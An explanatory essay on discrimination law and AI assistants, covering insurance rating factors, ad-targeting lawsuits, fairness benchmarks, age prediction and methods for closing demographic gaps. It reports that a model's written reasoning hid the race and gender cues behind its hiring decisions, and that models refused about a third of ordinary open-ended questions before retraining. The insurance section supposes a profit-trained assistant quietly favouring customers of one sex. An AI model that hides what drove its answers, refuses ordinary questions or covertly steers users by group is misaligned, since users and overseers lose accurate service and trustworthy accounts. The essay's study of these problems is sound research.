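| All women (10% smoke) | $200 |
| All men (30% smoke) | $300 |

Daniel doesn't smoke, but if his insurer sets prices by sex, he pays $300, twice his expected cost, because other men smoke. In Manhart, the Supreme Court refused to let an employer use group averages this way. If the insurer set prices by smoking instead, Daniel and a non-smoking woman would each pay $150. But insurers can't always measure the underlying cause of a cost difference, and in real life smoking doesn't explain the whole gap between men's and women's costs.

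Manhart did not change the rules for the ordinary insurance market. In Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris (1983), the Court held that an employer can't offer its staff annuities that pay women less per month, even if outside insurers provide them. Using the same mortality table can therefore be lawful when Anna buys an annuity herself and unlawful when she gets one through her job. An employer's benefits assistant would have to follow the stricter rule.

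### How states treat race, sex and age

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most insurance regulation to the states, so the permitted rating factors (traits used to set prices) vary by state and type of insurance.

| Insurance | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Individual life | Most states allow it | States allow it |
| Auto | Most states allow it, but California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan are among those that don't | Most states allow it, but Hawaii bans it and Massachusetts allows only a discount for older drivers |
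| Individual and small-group health | Federal law bans it | Federal law lets insurers charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest |

Insurance rules on group-based pricing don't follow a single principle, even within California. The state's insurance code requires individual life insurance prices to reflect sex where the data support a difference, but its auto insurance rules have banned sex as a pricing factor since 2019. California may treat auto insurance differently because drivers usually have to buy it, so fewer low-risk customers can leave when prices are the same for both sexes.

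Race is different because lawmakers have rejected it even where it predicts cost. In 1881 the insurer Prudential cut death benefits for Black policyholders by a third for the same premium, citing their higher mortality. If cost were the only test, that might have counted as fair discrimination. Many states now expressly ban race as a rating factor. Some state codes don't mention race for certain types of insurance, but Section 1981 forbids intentional racial discrimination in contracts nationwide.

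### Proxies that predict cost

Insurers still have a financial reason to use a trait after the law bans its use. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that software will therefore tend to find substitutes for the trait. They define proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact in which a neutral factor is useful to a business at least partly because it tracks a protected trait.

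One example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. The model is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic information, even if nobody at the insurer knows it. Although this mostly harms Black customers, membership probably isn't serving as a proxy for race, because it would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

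Insurers can test whether a factor is merely a proxy for sex by comparing people of the same sex. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to state insurance legislators, uses the example of an auto insurer that considers whether customers shop at a men's clothing store. Suppose men average $900 a year in claims and women $700, and that men make up 80 percent of the store's customers but 40 percent of everyone else. Shoppers then average $860 and other people $780. If shoppers and non-shoppers of the same sex have the same average claims, the $80 gap comes entirely from sex.

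Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies doesn't solve the problem, because the model will use less obvious ones. They also consider traditional disparate impact liability ineffective, because an insurer could defend a proxy on the ground that it predicts claims. Their alternatives include letting insurers use only factors that a regulator has approved, and requiring statistical models that isolate the predictive power of neutral factors. Building such a model requires data on the protected trait, which many companies avoid collecting.

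The argument applies most clearly to models trained to predict costs. An assistant that only explains policies is not trained to do this. But if an insurer trained its assistant to attract profitable customers, conversations would contain far more proxies, such as names, hobbies and health questions, than shopping records do.

### Colorado's rules on data and algorithms

Colorado has gone further than most states in regulating these proxies. *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), a section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, bans unfair discrimination through outside data and the algorithms that use it. The protected traits include race, religion, sex and disability, but not age.

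The statute partly combines the two ideas of fairness. It covers data or models that correlate with a protected trait and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, beyond what their reasonable link to insurance costs can explain. Suppose an insurer using a model based on shopping data charges one racial group $100 more on average, and cost differences reasonably explain $70 of that. The statute covers the remaining $30, but the insurer can still justify the $70 with cost data, which would alarm anyone who accepts Manhart's reasoning.

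Colorado has introduced its detailed rules in stages. The first regulation, adopted in September 2023, covered racial discrimination by life insurers, according to JD Supra (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the requirements to private auto insurance and health benefit plans from October 15, 2025. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the newly covered insurers had to comply fully by July 1, 2026. The society lists credit scores, shopping patterns and driving data from sensors as examples of outside data.

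Insurers must have documented principles and board-level oversight for these systems. According to AAIS's *Colorado Amends 3 CCR 702-10* (2025), the framework must help determine whether using the systems may result in unfair discrimination, as detected by the state's required quantitative testing.

The statute covers marketing as well as pricing and claims, so it could apply to an insurer's assistant that uses purchased consumer data to choose which policies to mention. The statute less clearly applies when the assistant uses only what the customer types. The provider of a general-purpose assistant isn't an insurer, so the statute probably doesn't cover it.

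### Europe ended pricing by sex

The EU eventually rejected any actuarial justification for treating men and women differently in insurance. A 2004 directive banned sex-based differences in prices and benefits but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged it.

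In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception that let insurers price by sex, effective December 21, 2012. The directive's purpose was equal treatment, and the Court held that an exception with no end date worked against that purpose. Insurers have since had to charge men and women the same for new policies, however good their data. They can still price by age and by other factors such as health or engine size.

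The ruling required insurers to charge men and women equal prices but left them more freedom in marketing. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment say that insurers may still aim advertising at men or women, as long as they don't refuse anyone a policy because of sex. An insurer might claim that its assistant's suggestions are advertising, but a user who asks which policies are available and is told about only some of them could reasonably argue that the insurer is restricting access.

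### Liapes v. Facebook

California courts have been stricter about advertising. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued Facebook under the Unruh Act in 2020, alleging that it withheld insurance ads from women and older people. One life insurance ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, another only to men aged 30 to 64, and a third only to men aged 30 to 49. She also did not receive four ads for auto insurance and four for services that compare auto insurance prices.

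According to her complaint, Facebook used age and sex at three points:

- **Audience selection:** Facebook made advertisers choose an age range and gender. The default included all adults, but its training materials encouraged advertisers to narrow it.
- **Lookalike audiences:** an advertiser supplied a list of people it wanted to reach, and Facebook used age and gender, among other data, to find similar users.
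- **Delivery:** Facebook's algorithm relied heavily on age and gender to choose who saw an ad, even if the advertiser had excluded nobody.

The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that the tools were neutral and that Section 230 protected Facebook. In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal reversed. Taking Liapes's allegations as true, it held that they described intentional discrimination, not just disparate impact, because the tools expressly used age and gender. It rejected the Section 230 defense because Facebook had required users to disclose these traits and had built the system that used them.

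The court did not accept Facebook's commercial reasons as a justification. A business may favor customers who meet a condition anyone could meet, such as presenting a coupon, but it may not discriminate by personal traits to increase profits. In a footnote, the court allowed for distinctions that a strong public policy supports, such as higher savings rates for older people, but Facebook hadn't argued that any such policy justified its system.

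*Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court disregarded how routinely life insurers vary prices by age and gender. The objection is fair for age, since older customers cost more to insure, but it doesn't explain the ads shown only to men. Women generally cost life insurers less than men do, so cost data would, if anything, support showing those ads to more women. Even for age, a higher expected cost supports a higher quote but doesn't by itself explain why a 48-year-old shouldn't hear about the policy.

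### After Liapes

The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents Liapes. There is no report of a ruling on whether Facebook discriminated.

In Shah v. Woodbury University (2025), a 37-year-old man sued only the university, claiming it had helped Facebook discriminate by limiting its ads to women aged 18 to 24. Eric Goldman's blog reports that the man lost because his complaint said Facebook's algorithm would have discriminated whatever the university chose. A user who sues an insurer for helping a model's developer discriminate could have the same problem, though she could also claim that the insurer itself gave her worse service.

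In Bouck v. Meta, a federal judge held in March 2026 that Liapes concerns people excluded from ads, not people targeted by them. If other courts agree, a user would have a stronger Unruh Act claim when an assistant leaves out a cheap policy than when it merely promotes an expensive one.

The most important follow-up is Haynie v. Google, in which two users over 60 allege that Google let advertisers aim insurance and bank ads at younger people. On June 11, 2026, a trial judge let the case proceed. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that supports Google, she accepted that businesses may treat age groups differently in pricing but held that advertising was different.

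The Washington Legal Foundation replies that if a bank may offer older people a special account, it must be able to tell them about the account. That argument is convincing for an account younger people can't open, but weaker for a policy that older people could buy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups add in their *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) that age often determines what people need. For example, Medicare supplements suit people turning 65, and a long term life policy may suit a young parent. The groups also warn that damages of at least $4,000 per violation would make businesses advertise less, because small firms can't afford to reach everyone.

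Gellis (2026), in *Another California Court Has Now Broken Media Advertising*, objects more broadly that ads are speech, not the goods or services the Unruh Act governs. She also points out that other California laws now require platforms to withhold some content by age. Google asked an appeals court to overturn the order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed that request as pending in August, and there is no report of a decision since.

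The objections based on advertising budgets and free speech are weaker for an insurer's assistant. A business pays for each additional person who sees an ad, but mentioning another policy to a customer who has already asked costs almost nothing. Describing the insurer's policies is also part of the service the customer came for.

### What can cost data justify in an answer?

Suppose Anna and Daniel, both 48, ask a life insurer's assistant about coverage. They have the same income, debts and children. Cost data may support some differences in the answers they get but not others.

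| Difference in the answer | Can cost data support it? |
|---|---|
| A different price | Yes, if the data show a difference and the state allows the factor |
| A smaller suggested amount of coverage | No, because the amount depends on what the family would need |
| A shorter explanation of exclusions | No |
| Not mentioning a policy the user could buy | Usually not, because the price can reflect the extra risk |
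| Not offering a policy because the user is over its age limit | Possibly, if the limit itself is lawful |

A mistake in the amount of coverage is probably the easiest to miss. If the assistant suggests $500,000 to Daniel and $250,000 to Anna, it may be assuming that he is the main earner. Mortality data can show what each $100,000 of coverage costs for a woman her age, but not how much money her children would need if she died.

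Cost data also can't easily justify failing to tell a customer about a policy. If an older customer costs $300 more to insure and the insurer is allowed to charge her that much extra, it loses nothing by telling her about the policy. If the higher price made the policy poor value for her, the assistant could reasonably recommend something else, but it should give her the price and the reason so that she can decide.

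The insurer has a stronger financial motive to stay silent when the law forbids it to price by the trait. In the auto insurance example, insuring a man costs $900 and insuring a woman costs $700. If the insurer must charge everyone $800, it gains $100 on each woman and loses $100 on each man. An assistant trained to increase profits could learn to describe the policy more enthusiastically to women. The insurer's prices would be legal, but it would be using sex to avoid men, whom it must charge the same as women. The cost difference explains this behavior but doesn't justify it, because lawmakers have already decided that the difference shouldn't count against men.

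Insurance codes mainly regulate insurers and the agents and brokers who sell policies, so the provider of a general-purpose assistant that only answers questions may not be covered. It could be covered if it earns commissions or helps users apply. In California, a user could also try a claim under the Unruh Act. But if the model picked up a pattern from training data, the provider could argue that it never chose to use age or gender, whereas Facebook had built both into its tools.

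Kearney and colleagues' audit didn't cover insurance, and evidence from other subjects doesn't show how assistants answer insurance questions. Because some price differences are lawful, an insurance audit would need to compare each estimate with the insurer's approved rates. Suppose those rates were $200 for Anna and $300 for Daniel, and the assistant told them to expect $240 and $300. An audit that compared only the two estimates could miss that Anna's was $40 too high. The audit would also need to record how much coverage the assistant suggested, which policies it mentioned and which exclusions it explained, and check whether each user was eligible for the policies it left out.

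## When may a provider take a user's group into account on purpose?

Taking a user's group into account is legally fairly safe when the group changes the correct answer, as with a drug whose recommended dose differs by sex, but riskier when the provider uses the group to guess what the user wants or can expect. Fixing a gap that an audit has found can also involve considering race or sex, which has carried its own legal risk since Ricci v. DeStefano (2009).

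### When the same answer is the wrong answer

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration told manufacturers to halve the recommended starting dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, from 10 milligrams to 5 for standard tablets, because women eliminate the drug more slowly than men. An assistant that gives everyone the men's dose range could leave a woman too drowsy to drive the next morning. Religion and age can matter too. A user who keeps kosher and asks for a week of dinners needs recipes that don't combine meat and dairy. An American about to turn 65 who asks about health insurance needs to hear about Medicare's enrollment deadline, because the premium for doctors' services generally rises by 10 percent for each full year of delay.

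In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognize such cases "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups alike. They then built eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions.

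Four of the tests cover facts, including US law. One question is whether a clothing store that bans headwear may forbid an interviewee from wearing a baseball cap or a hijab. It may forbid the cap but not the hijab, because Title VII requires employers to accommodate religious dress. The other four depend on value judgments, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a wheelchair user couldn't follow a discussion than to assume the same of a man with a briefcase.

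Each model is scored on difference awareness and contextual awareness. If it picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, its difference awareness is 0.60. If it also wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 questions where they don't, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always picks a group could score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

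GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was.

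In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the four value-based tests on ten models. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The follow-up column averages the results from three prompts, two that asked for an unbiased answer and one that only repeated the question. The next column shows the results when the model first had to decide whether group membership mattered.

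| Test | Difference awareness by default | After a follow-up prompt | After deciding first | Overall accuracy, default and deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% | 57% and 69% |
| Offensive statements | 27% | 12% | 44% | 60% and 69% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% | 60% and 52% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% | 68% and 61% |

Deciding first helped the model detect differences, but it also led the model to flag some that didn't exist. In the affirmative action test, it marked group membership as relevant in 97 percent of questions, when the correct share was half.

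A model can score low on these four tests without making a mistake. In the affirmative action test, the "correct" answer is that some well-paid occupations should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, and many people disagree with that. Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values. The questions are also about groups in general, so the tests don't show how an assistant uses what it knows about the person asking.

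Ordinary training isn't clearly the cause either. Wang and colleagues compared five models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and both scores improved. Some models also err in the opposite direction. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B only on whether a correct answer depended on group differences. The model answered yes to 89 percent of the questions, although yes was correct for only about half.

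### A test for relevance

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point, which is to remove the trait from the question and check whether the information needed to answer it changes. If a high school student asks about a Jewish ritual, the question needs the word "Jewish" but not "high school student".

This check alone would allow too much. The staffing agency from earlier sections could claim that Anna's sex is relevant to her salary question because women receive lower offers, but the Supreme Court rejected that use of averages in Manhart. Good intentions aren't enough either. In Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls (1991), a battery maker barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they could prove they were infertile. The company wanted to protect future children, but the Court held that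 the policy was disparate treatment and that the decision belonged to the parents.

Together, the check and the two cases suggest three questions:

1. Would a correct and complete answer change if the user's trait were different?
2. Does the trait itself matter, or could the assistant ask about the fact behind it?
3. Does the change add information, or does it remove an option or lower a figure?

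The case for using a trait is strong if it changes the correct answer, no better fact is readily available and the user loses nothing. No statute contains this test, and a court would start with the wording of the law that applied. But it gives sensible results for some borderline requests:

| Request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A woman asks about the usual starting dose of zolpidem | Use her sex, because she is unlikely to know how quickly her body eliminates the drug |
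| A 58-year-old asks for a plan to run 10 kilometers | Ask about fitness and injuries, for which age is a poor substitute |
| A woman asks about a job at a battery plant | Explain the risks of lead, including those to men's fertility, without suggesting another job |
| A user named Fatima asks for a restaurant | Give the usual list and mention which places serve halal food, or ask |
| A Muslim user asks about mortgages | Mention interest-free home finance as well as every loan it would show a Christian with the same finances |

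Zolpidem is the hardest of these to reconcile with Manhart, since some women eliminate the drug faster than some men. But the dose is a starting point that a doctor can adjust, whereas the pension deductions in Manhart cost women money they couldn't get back.

Even experts can misjudge when race is relevant. Until 2021, many American laboratories multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 1.16. This raised a result of 19 to 22, above the cutoff of 20 for starting to build up time on the transplant waiting list. A task force of two national kidney organizations then recommended a formula without race. An assistant trained on older medical texts might still apply the adjustment. But leaving race out isn't always better in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models that included race were better at correcting racial disparities.

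### Does stating a trait amount to consent?

A user who mentions that she is 61 hasn't agreed to let her age affect every later answer. As under Title VII, she also can't waive her protection against age discrimination at work in advance. A 1990 amendment to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets workers settle claims they already have, but not waive claims that arise after they sign the agreement.

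If a user specifically asks for scholarships for Latina engineers, the assistant can list them, as it should for anyone else who asks. A standing instruction such as "remember that I'm a woman and tailor your advice" is harder to interpret. The user may want health information that fits her or examples of how other women have negotiated, but she probably doesn't want a lower salary target. The assistant could use her sex where it passes the relevance test and ask her whether to use it in other cases.

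The objection that this is paternalistic is persuasive when the user can see what she gains and gives up, since adults should be free to choose an assistant that uses everything it knows about them. But Anna can't meaningfully agree to a figure of $118,000 if she never learns that Daniel gets $124,000 for the same question.

Consent matters more in European data protection law, which generally forbids companies to process data revealing a person's race, religion or health without a specific ground, such as explicit consent. This restriction doesn't cover sex or age. A worker's consent could allow an employer's assistant to store her religion, but it wouldn't excuse the employer if the assistant then offered her worse shifts because of her religion.

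### Telling users when identity shaped an answer

Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots obscured the influence of race on their recommendations, and they argue that assistants should disclose it. A model's own explanations would be the simplest form of disclosure, but they are unreliable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

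A provider could instead generate each answer twice, with and without the trait, and show a notice if the two differ. That would roughly double the computation, and because answers vary at random, many notices would be false alarms.

Disclosing which facts the assistant received would be easier. A line under the answer could state that the assistant had access to the user's saved age, with a button beside it to produce an answer without that information. The line wouldn't prove that age changed the answer, but the user could compare the two answers. This works for saved notes and account names but not for dialect, because the cue is in the wording of the question itself.

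Disclosure doesn't make unlawful tailoring lawful. A bank that told a customer it had left out two loans because of her race would be admitting to discrimination. Disclosure is more useful for lawful tailoring that a user might not want, such as restaurant suggestions based on her apparent ethnicity.

### Guessing age to protect minors

Age prediction, such as OpenAI's system for restricting ChatGPT users who seem to be under 18, is the clearest case of a provider using an inferred trait on purpose. Even an accurate system would misjudge many adults. If 5 percent of a service's million users are minors, a system that catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 3 percent of the adults would restrict 45,000 minors and 28,500 adults. About 39 percent of the people it restricted would be adults. A provider should also check who those adults are, because a system that relies on writing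 style might flag people with intellectual disabilities or limited English more often than others.

An adult whom an assistant mistakes for a minor could try to sue in California, where courts have applied the Unruh Act to age discrimination. In Candelore v. Tinder (2018), a state appeals court let users aged 30 and over challenge the higher prices a dating app charged them. But in Koire v. Metro Car Wash (1985), the California Supreme Court said that businesses may keep children out of bars and adult bookstores, because other laws forbid selling them alcohol or harmful material. Blocking sexual roleplay for minors is more like keeping them out of an adult bookstore than like charging older users more, and an adult blocked by mistake loses little if they can lift the block quickly.

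Other laws encourage or require providers to treat minors differently. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a general-audience service to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires extra precautions for users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. These requirements depend on the company knowing that the user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. A second California law, as signed in October 2025, would replace some of the guessing about age from 2027 by requiring operating systems to ask for the user's age and pass an age bracket to apps.

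The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that protecting minors can inconvenience adults. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The ruling concerned sexual material, so it doesn't settle how far a state could restrict ordinary chatbot answers.

These justifications cover only the protective purpose. If a system also estimated adults' ages, concern for a 15-year-old couldn't justify suggesting a lower salary to a user it estimated to be in her sixties. A provider can reduce the risk of such suggestions by using the age estimate only to select safety rules and keeping it out of the text the model receives.

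### Four ways to close a measured gap

When an audit finds an unwanted gap, a provider can hide the user's identity from the model, instruct the model to ignore it, retrain the model or edit its internal calculations.

**Hiding identity** is easy if the cue is an account name, because the provider can stop sending it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a method for traits that users state in their questions. One model finds the identity terms, a second judges whether each is relevant, another rewrites the question without the irrelevant ones, and the assistant answers the new version. An optional last step adapts the style to the user and checks that the content hasn't changed.

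The researchers tested three open models with 18 identities and measured how far each identity's score was from the average. Their method reduced this variation by 57 to 89 percent, depending on the benchmark, but the original variation was usually under one percentage point, so the absolute improvement was small. Human reviewers separately checked 500 rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8 percent of the rewrites. The method covers only traits that users state, not those a model might infer from dialect or earlier conversations.

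Telling a model not to use the user's identity is easy but unreliable. In the same study, this instruction reduced variation on three benchmarks but increased it by 32 percent on the fourth, which tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

Karvonen and Marks found a similar weakness in hiring. They gave several models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, along with one of four instructions against bias. The instructions worked in a simple test. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. The gaps always favored Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Instructions also closed the approval gap in the mortgage study described in the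 section on lending, but a lender would need to test them again with its own full prompt.

*Fairness Pruning* (2026) cautions that **retraining** usually alters all of a model's weights at once, including those that support its general abilities. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on worked explanations of when group differences matter. Its accuracy rose from 39.0 to 68.8 percent, mostly because it stopped reporting differences where there were none. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, refusals fell from 34.3 to 3.0 percent.

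But the training also made some explanations worse. When asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the partly trained model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The researchers found 435 explanations that had become more harmful and reduced the number to 119 with further training.

Retraining can also make a bias harder to see. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared a model before and after training meant to make it safer. The trained version was less likely to agree with openly racist statements. But when asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with negative and positive words, it paired "black" with the negative ones 91.4 percent of the time, up from 64.1 percent before the training. The researchers suggest that the trained version treated the two words as colors and so no longer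 recognized that race was involved.

**Editing internal representations** produced the most consistent results. Karvonen and Marks ran each open model on invented texts that differed in race or gender and recorded its internal numbers. The difference between the two groups' averages gave them a direction, u, that tracks the trait. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

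v′ = v − (p − b)u

Here v is the model's original list of numbers, v′ is the edited list, p is the original position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If White-associated texts average 4 along u and Black-associated texts average 2, the midpoint is 3, and the edit moves every résumé to 3.

The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the researchers signaled race through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse, instead of a name. Removing names would not help in that case, because the college would still signal race. The edit lowered scores on a standard general-knowledge exam by between 0.1 points, for Mistral Small, and 3.7 points, for the smaller Gemma-3 model.

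The experiment covered only résumé screening, two races and two genders, so it doesn't show that the edit would fix salary advice to users. A deployer can't make such an edit to a closed model accessed over the internet. The gains for dialect are smaller so far. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that a related technique outperformed both retraining and prompting in six models, but reduced their preference for standard English by only 7 to 21 percent on one measure.

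### How a correction can become discrimination

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to choose new lieutenants and captains for its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 58 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 percent of Black candidates and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate on either exam scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

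In Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the exam results because of race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The unequal pass rates weren't enough, because the exams were job-related and the city couldn't show that it had refused an equally valid alternative. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

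Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer whose screening model selects white applicants much more often than Black applicants. If the employer retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller racial gap, a court could treat that as racial discrimination.

Scholars disagreed about this risk before the Court's most recent decisions on race. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argue that courts would probably regard most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action, because they involve adjusting a system with race in mind. Ho and Xiang look for a safer legal basis in cases on government contracts, where a public body may use race to remedy discrimination it was responsible for, in proportion to the evidence.

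Pauline Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers can remove bias from a model without classifying anyone by race, so doing this shouldn't trigger strict scrutiny, the demanding test that courts apply to racial classifications. She argues that developers always have to choose between data sets, goals and designs, and that no applicant is entitled to the most biased version. On this view, Ricci concerned people who had already taken an exam and earned a result. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that courts might read the case this narrowly, since many candidates had spent months preparing.

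Kim's distinction is persuasive, but the Court has moved closer to the position Ho and Xiang feared. It ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023. Banks and colleagues argue that, by the logic of Callais, only an effort to counter intentional discrimination would justify taking race into account. In a 2024 dissent, Justice Alito argued that even a race-neutral admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if a school adopts it to change the racial makeup of its student body. If a majority accepted that view, choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap would be risky even if the model never received anyone's race.

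### Measuring a gap, choosing a model and changing an answer

The legal risk depends on what the provider does with the result of an audit.

| Step | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap | Send the same question with many different names | Low, because no user's treatment changes |
| Choosing a model or prompt for everyone | Stop sending names, or switch to a model with a smaller gap | Disputed, and higher if the aim is equal averages |
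| Changing answers by group | Add 5 percent to every salary figure for women | High |

Measuring whether an assistant's answers differ by group is the easiest use to defend. A counterfactual audit can use invented people, so the provider doesn't need to record any real user's race. The main drawback is that if the audit finds a gap, a claimant could later cite the provider's knowledge of it as evidence of intent.

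A provider might choose a model or prompt for everyone in two situations that Ricci doesn't separate. In the first, the provider objects only to the results, as New Haven did with an exam that never took race into account. In the second, race is already affecting the answer, as when an assistant lowers its figure because a name suggests that the user is Black. Removing the name stops that, and even a strict believer in colorblindness should find this hard to oppose. Karvonen and Marks's edit is similar. Building it required examples labeled by race, but it treats every résumé the same way, and in their experiments it removed an advantage for Black candidates.

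A provider has less legal protection if a neutral factor, such as a career break or a dialect, causes the gap between groups and the provider keeps adjusting the model until their averages match. The provider can reduce its legal risk by giving a reason for the adjustment that is unrelated to group averages. For example, it could explain that dialect is irrelevant to what a job should pay, so questions with the same facts should get the same figure.

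Changing individual answers by race or sex is the hardest use to justify. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, even to offset a test's bias. Outside employment, Section 1981 can limit racial preferences in contracts, and in 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to block a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. Congress has allowed some exceptions, such as special purpose credit programs, but none covers salary advice from an assistant.

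A group adjustment would also be inaccurate. If the staffing agency added 5 percent to every woman's figure, Anna would get $123,900, close to Daniel's $124,000. But a female nurse whose figure already matched a male nurse's would get 5 percent more than he did, and he could sue. If the agency instead withheld the user's name and sex from the model, Anna and Daniel would get the same figure, apart from random variation, and so would the two nurses.
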